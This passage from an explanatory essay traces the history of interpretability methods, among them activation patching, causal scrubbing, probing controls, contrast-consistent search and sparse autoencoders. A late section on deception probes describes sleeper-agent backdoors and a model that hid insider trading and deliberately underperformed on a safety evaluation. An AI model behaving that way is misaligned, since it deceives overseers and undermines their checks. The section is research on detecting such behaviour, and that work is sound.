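Citations connect each step in this history. Vig and colleagues cited Giulianelli. Geiger and colleagues cited both, and the ROME paper cited Vig. Belinkov worked on both Vig's mediation study and ROME. So safety researchers received the method from people who knew where it came from, and Nanda's guide later misattributed it to ROME. The guide also, oddly, counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but not ROME, which relies on it, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out.

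### Testing a whole explanation

Patching tests one component at a time, but an explanation such as Wang's covers many components and how they interact. Two groups developed ways to test such explanations as a whole. Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and others at Stanford built on the theory of *causal abstraction*, which defines when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces this work from the 2020 paper through the theory published in 2021 and 2022. The second group, safety researchers at Redwood Research, published *Causal Scrubbing* in December 2022.

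Both methods take the same kind of hypothesis, an algorithm together with a list of which parts of the network carry out which of its steps. They test it differently:

| | Stanford's interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Where a new activation comes from | any other input | an input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, or a random one if it calls the activation irrelevant |
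| What should happen | the output changes as the algorithm predicts | performance stays the same |
| Score | share of swaps with the predicted output | share of performance that remains |

Redwood's post gives the example of a network that receives three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part C is irrelevant, and part D combines the results of A and B. Causal scrubbing can replace A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. It can replace C's activation with one from any input. It makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all at once, and checks whether the network's answers are still correct. The Stanford method also makes swaps that should change the answer. For example, copying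 A's activation from (1, 0, 4) into a run on (5, 0, 7) should change the network's answer from yes to no.

The methods can therefore give different results. Suppose someone claims that A, B and C each carry a complete copy of the input, and that D receives all three copies but uses only A's to compute the answer. Causal scrubbing can then replace an activation only with one from an identical input, which changes nothing, so this false hypothesis gets a perfect score. An interchange intervention shows that it is false. If A's activation from (1, 0, 4) is copied into a run on (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis predicts no, but the network still receives the 6 through B and outputs yes.

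Causal scrubbing can be stricter in other cases. Stanford's early tests changed one step of the algorithm at a time. If a network computes the same answer five times and takes a majority vote, changing one copy never changes the result, so such a test can accept a hypothesis that gives the copies the wrong roles. Causal scrubbing changes several steps at once. It also gives each path through the network its own copy of the input, so it can mix more inputs than ordinary swaps can. However, the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Causal scrubbing also compares average performance, so if a swap makes one answer worse and another better by the same amount, the two changes cancel out.

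Redwood's main post compares causal scrubbing with ablation and causal tracing but doesn't mention interchange interventions. When a reader pointed out the similarity to the Stanford work, the reply was that the algorithm was "pretty different" although it addressed a related problem. Another reader then listed four differences, and a later commenter judged that newer work from Stanford had removed all but one of them. It is unclear from the exchange whether Redwood's researchers had read the earlier papers. They seem likely to have developed their method independently, since they credit Wang's study of GPT-2 as a strong inspiration and their test works noticeably differently. But the core operation, replacing an activation with its value on another input to test a proposed algorithm, dated from two years earlier.

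### What causal scrubbing found

Redwood's researchers used their method to check the standard two-head account of induction heads in a two-layer model, where it preserved only 35% of performance. They raised this to 86% by letting the heads match up to three tokens instead of one and letting information take more routes. For a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, their full explanation preserved 72% of performance.

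They argued that random values from real inputs make a better test than zeros or averages, because a constant can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Morcos and colleagues had encountered a version of this problem in 2018, when fixing neurons at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero. Causal tracing has the same problem, since noise also produces unnatural activations.

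The scores are hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, said some months later that he had been wrong to think he knew what they meant. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on artificial graphs where the right answer was known. The method recognized true hypotheses and measured how wrong others were, but it had limitations. Redwood's own post gives one of these limitations, which is that causal scrubbing can't tell which of two properties the network uses if they always occur together in the data.

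In a later review, Shlegeris called the negative results the main contribution and said they had led Redwood to abandon interpretability research. He suspected that few others had adopted the method partly because it "makes your explanations look bad". His suspicion may be unfair to researchers who avoided the method because it is slow and complicated, but it is a good reason to be cautious about explanations that nobody has tested this way.

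*Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) showed that mediation analysis, the erasure method INLP and circuit explanations are special cases of causal abstraction. Later versions of the theory also cover causal scrubbing.

### The return of gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component it tests. The prompt about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so testing all 144 heads of a small GPT-2 at every position takes 2,016 runs. In 2023 Nanda proposed *attribution patching*, which estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. It assumes that *m* changes at a constant rate as an activation moves from its corrupted value to its clean one:

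change in m ≈ (a clean − a corrupted) · ∇m

where ∇m is the gradient of *m* with respect to the activation in the corrupted run. Suppose the important head outputs (1, 2) on the corrupted prompt and (3, 1) on the clean one, and the gradient is (1.2, −0.4). The difference is (2, −1), so the estimate is 2.4 + 0.4 = 2.8. Actually patching the head changed *m* by 3.

The estimate can fail badly when the rate isn't constant. If *m* depends on a neuron through ReLU(a − 2), and *a* is 1 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean one, patching raises *m* by 2. But the ReLU is flat at *a* = 1, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that flat regions in attention caused errors of this kind, and proposed corrections.

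Attribution patching uses the same formula as a common type of saliency map. The saliency map multiplies each pixel by the gradient of the class score, which estimates how the score would change if the pixel went from black to its actual value. Attribution patching replaces the pixel with an activation and the black image with a corrupted prompt. As Saphra and Wiegreffe note, a community that had once set itself apart from saliency maps was now using gradient attribution too.

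The revival was reasonable because attribution patching has a more precise meaning than most saliency maps did, since it estimates the result of an experiment that researchers can run. They can use it to find promising heads, then patch those heads to check. They could also reduce its errors with existing methods such as *integrated gradients*, a 2017 saliency method that averages the gradient along the path between the two values. In the ReLU example, the slope is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3, and multiplying it by the difference of 3 gives exactly 2. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* had already linked integrated gradients to interchange interventions in January 2023, and in 2024 Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov used integrated gradients to find circuits.

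### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

After tracing pointed to the middle layers, the ROME researchers also changed the weights of one of these layers so that the model would, for example, place a landmark in a different city. The edits worked, which they took as support for their account of where the model stores facts.

Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal, Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun tested this reasoning in 2023, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. They found essentially no such relationship. Edits often succeeded in layers that tracing had not identified, and the tracing result for a fact didn't help in choosing which layer to edit.

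The tracing results can still be correct. Restoring an activation shows that the information at that point is enough to recover the answer. Editing depends on where a change in the weights can override the answer, and because every layer adds to the same vectors, a change in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. But a successful edit is no longer evidence that researchers found where the model stores a fact. This is a reason to test edits in several layers when trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey still includes editing through localization among the safety applications of interpretability.

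### Circuits since 2023

Researchers have since automated much of the search for circuits. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues published ACDC, which tests connections between components by removing them one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. Others replaced its many patching runs with gradient estimates, and from 2024 researchers applied the same estimates to sparse autoencoder features. In 2025 Anthropic used a simplified replacement for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku to trace how features influence one another. It then checked some of the paths by intervening on the original model.

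Redundancy remains a problem even when the search for circuits is automated. If two heads can each supply the right name, a circuit with either one alone reproduces the model's answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this is common in large networks, where many incompatible explanations can fit the same behavior. It cites studies in which circuits changed with minor experimental choices or failed on new inputs, and one in which patching a direction misled researchers by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. It recommends more varied and better targeted interventions. In the two-head example, corrupting each head alone and then both together could distinguish their contributions.

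Shlegeris concluded from causal scrubbing that researchers should judge methods that use a model's internals by how much they help with some other task. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to tools that read a model's activations. AI agents tried to predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behavior, and those with the tools did no better than those that only read the transcript.

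## Probes, random networks and other control experiments

An interpretability method can produce a convincing result even on a network that has learned nothing. A probe may recover grammatical information from a network with random weights, and a saliency map may outline a bird whether or not the network can recognize one. NLP and vision researchers designed control experiments to check for this problem in 2018 and 2019. Safety researchers encountered it again after 2022, rediscovering the criticism as well as a method.

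### What a probe's accuracy means

To train a probe, a researcher runs a network on labeled examples, saves the activations of one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from them. The network's own weights stay fixed. For parts of speech, a linear probe takes the activation vector h for a word and computes

softmax(Ah + b)

where A and b are learned, and softmax turns the resulting scores into a probability for each part of speech. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences. Some concept vectors come from the same kind of classifier, but there the researcher wants the direction it finds.

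A probe's high accuracy shows that the labels can be predicted from the activations, but not that the network computed this information or uses it. Establishing that the network uses it requires an intervention. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. For example, a large classifier can learn to recognize cats from raw pixels, even though nobody would say that the pixels represent the concept "cat".

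Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to extract it. For example, if a label is 1 when exactly one of two neurons is active, no linear probe can predict it reliably from those neurons, even though they determine it completely.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares how much recurrent networks learn about grammar from four training tasks: language modeling, translation, predicting the next sentence and reproducing the input. It also includes untrained networks with weights drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1.

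Their probes, which had a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, predicted each word's part of speech or its "supertag", one of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbors. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on all the labeled sentences and on 1% of them. The first row is a baseline that uses no network and gives every word its most frequent tag.

| Source of the prediction | Part of speech, all data | Part of speech, 1% | Supertag, all data | Supertag, 1% |
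|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 89.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| Untrained network, first layer | 93.8% | 74.5% | 85.4% | 62.0% |
| Best language model | 97.0% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 83.9% |

With all the data, the untrained network tagged parts of speech with 93.8% accuracy, about three points below the best language model. With 1% of the data, it did worse than guessing the most frequent tag. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the network had learned grammar.

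Zhang and Bowman suspected that hidden states in a network with random weights still carry traces of the neighboring words, so a probe with enough examples can memorize which combinations of words go with which tags. To check, they trained probes to identify the neighboring words. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any of the trained ones. Training had evidently made grammar easier to extract while discarding some information about the exact words.

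Earlier work had found that parts of speech are easier to read from the first layer of translation models than from the second. The untrained networks used as a control had the same pattern, with accuracy of about 94% in the first layer and 90% in the second. The architecture alone could therefore explain the finding, without the networks learning to process simple grammar early.

Zhang and Bowman cited two precedents for using untrained networks as a baseline. Alexis Conneau and colleagues had used them in a study of sentence vectors earlier that year, and an older line of research called reservoir computing trains only a final classifier on top of a fixed random network.

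### Saliency maps that ignore the network

Vision researchers published a similar test a few weeks later. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of the labels. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't explain how the images relate to the labels.

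Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using the classifier.

Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients and "gradient times input" still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original map. The outline can survive because the input is part of the calculation. For two pixels with values 1 and 0 and gradients w₁ and w₂, gradient times input gives (w₁, 0). The dark pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, so the map of a white digit on a black background always looks like the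 digit. A viewer could easily mistake this for evidence that the network uses the right pixels.

Later work suggested that the test was less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks on images and text and found that the outcome depended on how the weights were randomized. A method that fails may therefore still be useful on other data. Passing shows that a method's maps depend on the weights, but the maps could still be wrong.

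The vision and NLP groups seem to have developed their controls independently. Adebayo and colleagues credited their label test to research on whether networks can memorize random labels, while Zhang and Bowman took their baseline from work on sentence vectors. The founders of mechanistic interpretability had reason to know about the vision result, since doubts about saliency maps were why Chris Olah wanted a new name for his research.

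### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang kept the trained network and changed the labels. Their *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same in every sentence. "Dog" might become a preposition and "quickly" a noun. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A good probe should do well on the real task and badly on the control:

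selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe scored only 0.1 points higher on the real task, and it could learn almost any assignment of tags, so its high score is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe of this kind did slightly better on the random rule (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

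Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity on parts of speech to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, switches off random neurons during training, but it didn't reliably raise selectivity.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because the identity of each word is easier to read from that layer.

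*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputed the assumption that any success on the control task comes from the probe, because a random tag depends on the word's identity, which the network does represent. The paper's own probe, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on the control task, 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov had proposed an alternative measure in 2020. As Barez and colleagues describe it, this measure counts a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy, so a property that only a complicated probe can extract is considered less well encoded.

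NLP researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, built one for part-of-speech tagging.

### Is attention an explanation?

Many recurrent networks of the 2010s used attention to classify texts. Such a network computed a hidden state hₜ and a weight αₜ for each word, with the weights adding up to 1, and based its prediction on the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reasons for the prediction.

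Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice in two ways. They first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output when the word is removed. In networks that read the text in both directions, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

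Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In a scathing film review, the original network attended mostly to "waste". They found weights that favored "was" instead, and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights for this review typically changed the output by only 0.006. Different weights can give the same prediction because a recurrent network mixes information across a sentence. If the hidden states for "waste" and "was" both reflect the angry tone and each gives a score of −4, any weighted average of those scores is also −4.

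Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but thought that Jain and Wallace's second experiment lacked controls. They trained networks in which every word had equal weight. On two sets of news articles, these networks did almost as well as those with learned attention (F1 scores of 0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942). Such datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains a network's predictions, because learned attention barely improves performance on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight networks that differed only in their random seed. On one medical dataset, the attention weights for one class varied a lot between seeds, which made Jain and Wallace's altered weights look less extreme.

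They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, whereas a real network has to produce all its attention weights with one set of parameters. So they trained whole networks to give predictions similar to the original network's but with different attention weights. They then tested the weights by giving them to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this model's F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original network's weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights evidently contained information about which words mattered. But on a dataset about anemia, the alternative weights did just as well (0.932, against 0.931 for the original ones), so whether the original weights are more informative than the alternatives depends on the task.

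The disagreement was partly about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace thought that the words "waste" and "was" couldn't both be responsible for the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides one of several possible explanations. Circuit researchers later faced the same difficulty when they found different circuits that reproduced the same behavior.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) suggested using saliency methods instead of attention, because they are designed to measure how important each input is. One of the methods it cited, integrated gradients, had produced maps that kept the outline of the bird in Adebayo's test. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic researchers still present attention patterns as a kind of saliency map, though they more often check them with interventions.

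### Looking for truth without labels

Safety researchers have a special reason to use probes, because a language model may write something false even when its activations contain the right answer, for example when it imitates someone who is mistaken. If models come to know more than people do, nobody will be able to supply reliable labels for an ordinary probe. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) therefore proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which searches the activations, without using labels, for a direction that represents truth.

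CCS turns each question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". It records the model's activations for both and subtracts the average of each group, so that the probe can't just detect the word "yes". The probe then assigns the two statements probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, because exactly one of the two statements is true. The second discourages the probe from always outputting 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, so someone still has to work out which end of the direction means "true". Across ten datasets and six models, CCS was on average 4 percentage points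 more accurate than asking the model directly.

In the 2023 post that criticized the safety community's work on superposition, Stephen Casper also criticized this paper. He wrote that it called its classifier a probe but didn't engage with the literature on probing, in which others had already trained probes without labels. He thought "contrastive probing" would have been a clearer name, though he described his objections to the paper's terms as nitpicks. The paper's authors probably knew about probing, since one of them, Dan Klein, is a longtime NLP researcher.

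In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested CCS and a probe trained on labeled statements. Both failed to generalize in basic ways. For example, the supervised probe did badly on statements containing "not" after training on statements without it. They also argued that consistency isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs, because other properties of statements are consistent too.

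Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this last point in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Their result applies to any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. A classifier that answers "yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "no" to all others gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for the questions with animals, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. Its loss is zero, although it uses no information about the right answers.

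CCS tends to find whichever suitable property is most prominent in the activations. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that, after the averages are subtracted, the activations for the "yes" statements are (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The first number is positive if "yes" is correct, and the second is positive if the question mentions an animal. The "no" statements have the same activations with the signs reversed. A probe with weights (1, 0) detects whether "yes" is correct. It assigns probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 to the two statements in each pair, for a loss of 0.07. A probe with weights (0, 1) detects whether the question mentions an animal. It assigns 0.95 and 0.05, for a loss of 0.002, so training would favor this probe.

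*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the failure similarly. CCS subtracts the averages to remove the most prominent difference within the pairs, which is between "yes" and "no", and assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

### Would the older controls have caught it?

Running CCS on an untrained network would have revealed some of these errors. Random weights preserve a lot of information about words, so CCS might well find the animal direction there too, which would be a warning. But this control wouldn't help if the trained model had learned the wrong property, such as what a character in the text believes.

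Hewitt and Liang's control task can't be applied directly to CCS, because CCS uses no labels and so can't memorize random ones. But researchers can still give CCS something meaningless to find and check whether it finds it. Farquhar and colleagues did this by adding one of two irrelevant words to each question. CCS often separated the two words instead of the right and wrong answers. Anyone familiar with control tasks could have adapted them this way in 2022.

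An intervention that changed the activations along the animal direction would have given a different kind of evidence. If the model's output changed, that would show that the model uses the direction, but not that the direction represents truth.

The closest precedent for Farquhar's proof about CCS comes from research on disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2018 that unlabeled data alone can't identify the true factors behind arbitrary data. Farquhar similarly proved that many different properties satisfy consistency equally well, so the method needs some further assumption to choose among them. The disentanglement result would have been a better warning for CCS than any single probing control.

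### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues extended the untrained-network test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and labeled the features with an automated method. The labels scored about as well as those for trained transformers.

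The likely reason resembles what Zhang and Bowman found in recurrent networks. A random transformer still carries information about which token it is processing, so an SAE can find a feature that responds only to the word "river". A language model will describe this feature correctly, and the description will predict its activations well, even though the feature reflects the text rather than anything the transformer has learned.

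The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. It was later retitled to criticize the scores instead, which fits the evidence better. Because trained and random models get similar average scores, a high average score isn't evidence of learned computation. The features can still differ, and a trained model may have abstract features that a random one lacks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), whose title echoes Adebayo's, cites Heap's paper and examines whether SAEs beat random baselines.

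### Dead salmon and significance tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Spots in the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions because the standard analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number that would look significant by chance.

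The paper proposes testing every interpretability result against the same analysis of randomized networks. If k out of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the *p*-value is

(1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If four of the random networks match the trained network, the p-value is 5/101, or about 0.05.

In the first experiment, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

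The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already present in the word embeddings and remains after a pass through random layers. The comparison measures what the trained layers add.

A third experiment repeated part of a 2024 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who had trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. In Pythia-160M, the embeddings of place names alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the embeddings passed through random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did somewhat better than probes on the embeddings, and by the end of the network they did clearly better than probes on the random layers. The trained layers therefore improve the model's representation of location, but most of the information the probe uses is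 already in the embeddings.

The paper presents its random-network test as an extension of earlier practice, citing Adebayo, Conneau, Hewitt and Heap. It revives that practice and adds a general significance test. It calls passing the test a low bar, since an explanation can do better than the random-network baseline and still be only one of many that fit.

### Probes for deception

Safety researchers now want to use probes to raise an alarm when a model is deceiving someone. This requires only that the relevant information be present in the model's activations, so the objection that probes don't establish causation matters less. The more important question is whether the probe responds to deception or to something that usually accompanies it.

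In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on *sleeper agents*, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, such as a particular year. As the probe's direction, they used the difference between a model's activations when it answers "yes" and when it answers "no" to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" Barez and colleagues report that this direction identified triggered behavior with an AUROC above 99%, although the examples used to find it included neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. MacDiarmid's group thought that the triggered and normal activations were so far apart that many directions could separate them. If so, the result is encouraging for detecting this kind of backdoor but is weak evidence that the probe found a general representation of danger.

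Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used more demanding tests in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them on situations in which Llama 3.3 70B hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC for distinguishing honest from deceptive answers ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. To control for false alarms, they set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chats. It then caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. They still judged the probe too unreliable to be a robust defense.

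Even a 1% false alarm rate is high if deception is rare. If 100 out of 100,000 answers are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them also flags about 999 honest answers, so fewer than one in ten of its alarms is correct.

Lie detectors do worse on wider tests. *Liars' Bench*, a collection of more than 70,000 honest and dishonest answers from four open models, found that existing detectors consistently miss some kinds of lies, especially when the text alone doesn't reveal that the model is lying. This suggests that some probes depend on cues in the text. Comparing them with a classifier given only the text would show how much. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) concerns failures on role-play and other spurious correlations, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for probes aimed at particular kinds of deception. Both papers cite Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism, as does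 *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026).

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts Hewitt and Liang's control to modern models. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. To control for this, the paper trained new probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat these controls, with an average lead in AUROC of about 0.26 on a Qwen model and 0.28 on a Llama model. Developers of a deception probe could run the same test by shuffling the labels only among answers on the same topic or in the same role-play.

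## Why the methods were forgotten and found again

The seven histories differ more than the word "rediscovery" suggests. Each interval below runs from the earliest clear precedent to the later work.

| Method | First appearance | Reappearance | Interval | Kind of rediscovery | New the second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic neuron labels | image networks, 2017 | language model, 2023 | 6 years | new method for the same question | English descriptions without labeled data |
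| Feature visualization | images, 2009 | text, 2018 and 2024 | 9 and 15 years | acknowledged revival | search over words, penalty for unlikely text |
| Concept vectors | word embeddings, 2013 | steering, 2023 | 10 years | acknowledged revival under a new name | open-ended text, concepts such as lying |
| Superposition | disentangling, 2012 | toy models, 2022 | 10 years | partly a renaming | when overlapping directions pay off |
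| Dictionary learning | photographs, 1996 | sparse autoencoders, 2022 | 26 years | acknowledged revival | millions of features from a commercial model |
| Activation patching | language models, 2020 | safety research, 2022 | 2 years | acknowledged revival, with one variant probably independent | tests of a whole explanation |
| Control experiments | probes and saliency maps, 2018 | sparse autoencoders, 2025 | 7 years | criticism rediscovered, tests revived with citations | a general significance test |

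None of the seven cases is simply a rediscovery by researchers unaware of earlier work. Safety researchers credited the inventors of dictionary learning from the start, whereas OpenAI's announcement of its neuron labels mentioned no earlier automatic method. The intervals also depend on where one starts counting. Dictionary learning reached safety research 26 years after it was applied to photographs, but only one year after it was applied to BERT.

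The researchers who wrote the later papers knew the classics but missed more recent work in NLP. The first report on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) cited sparse coding from 1996 but not the 2021 dictionary for BERT, which appeared at an NLP workshop. *Representation Engineering* cited word arithmetic from 2013 and the gender direction from 2016, but left out four NLP papers on steering and erasure from 2019 to 2022. *Toy Models of Superposition* cited a neuroscience paper from 1989 but not the 2016 paper on word senses.

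NLP researchers knew of that work. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis at the two leading NLP conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023. Most citations to such papers came from research on other topics. So if the methods were forgotten, it was only outside NLP.

### Separate places to publish

The NLP and AI safety interpretability communities took shape at almost the same time. In a timeline for the BlackboxNLP workshop, Wiegreffe (2024) dates the first use of "mechanistic interpretability" to March 2020 and the first interpretability track at an ACL conference to July 2020. At the time, safety researchers shared their results mainly on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, some advised against publishing because they thought the research would advance dangerous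 AI capabilities. Others wanted more contact with academics. Safety researchers may have thought that NLP researchers stayed away from the forums because they weren't interested, but many NLP researchers didn't know the community existed.

Academic databases were little help. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science, a large index of academic papers, and found 960 papers for 2024 under "interpretable machine learning" but only 23 under "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning". Such databases don't include blog and forum posts, and some researchers do closely related work without calling it "mechanistic interpretability". In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) found the most accessible introductions to the field scattered across blogs and lists.

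This better explains why NLP researchers overlooked the safety community than why the safety community overlooked them, because forum posts were hard to find, while ACL papers are free online. Forum authors instead lacked a reviewer from the older field. When Cunningham's team announced its SAE paper, a reader pointed out missing references but didn't mention the research on word vectors, which an NLP reviewer might well have known.

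ACL's rules on preprints also contributed to the separation by discouraging mechanistic researchers from submitting papers until ACL changed the rules in 2024. Even after mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences, they preferred general machine learning conferences and new workshops of their own.

### Vision at the center of machine learning

Someone who followed those general conferences before 2021 would have read much more about images than text. *Against Monodomainism* (Saphra, 2021) reports a search of ICML 2020 papers that found 541 citing CVPR, the main vision conference, and 169 citing any of several ACL conferences. The difference was even larger for datasets, with 264 papers mentioning MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 16 mentioning either of two standard text collections.

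Saphra borrowed a term from linguistics and called vision the "unmarked" domain of machine learning. When two words differ only by a prefix, linguists call the one without it the unmarked, or default, form. Researchers who studied image classifiers could say that they worked on "machine learning", while those who studied language models had to add "and natural language processing".

These are rough keyword counts from one conference, and they cover all of machine learning, not just interpretability. But they fit the references in *Representation Engineering*, which covers vision research on concept vectors much more thoroughly than NLP research. The counts don't explain why OpenAI's announcement left out Network Dissection, a prominent vision paper.

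### New architectures and new names

NLP papers were also hard for outsiders to read. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) describes how understanding them used to require specialized training in computational linguistics. Once both fields used transformers, vision and NLP researchers felt that they could easily read each other's papers. A newcomer in 2021 could therefore follow a paper on BERT but might see little use in one on recurrent networks or word embeddings.

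This probably explains some of the gaps in the SAE papers. Cunningham's team, for example, found Yun's dictionary for BERT but not the older ones for word vectors. The same explanation can't account for the gaps in *Representation Engineering*, because two of the missing papers steered GPT-2, a transformer much like the models Zou and colleagues studied.

New names made earlier work harder to find. A search for "sparse autoencoder" won't find "discourse atoms", and a search for "superposition" won't find most research on disentanglement. But different names don't necessarily divide a field. NLP researchers had four names for probing in 2018, and they still met at the same workshop and cited one another. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that researchers usually settle disagreements over terms by discussing them in shared venues. The safety and NLP communities had few such venues, so the different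 names lasted longer and did more harm.

### What newcomers read

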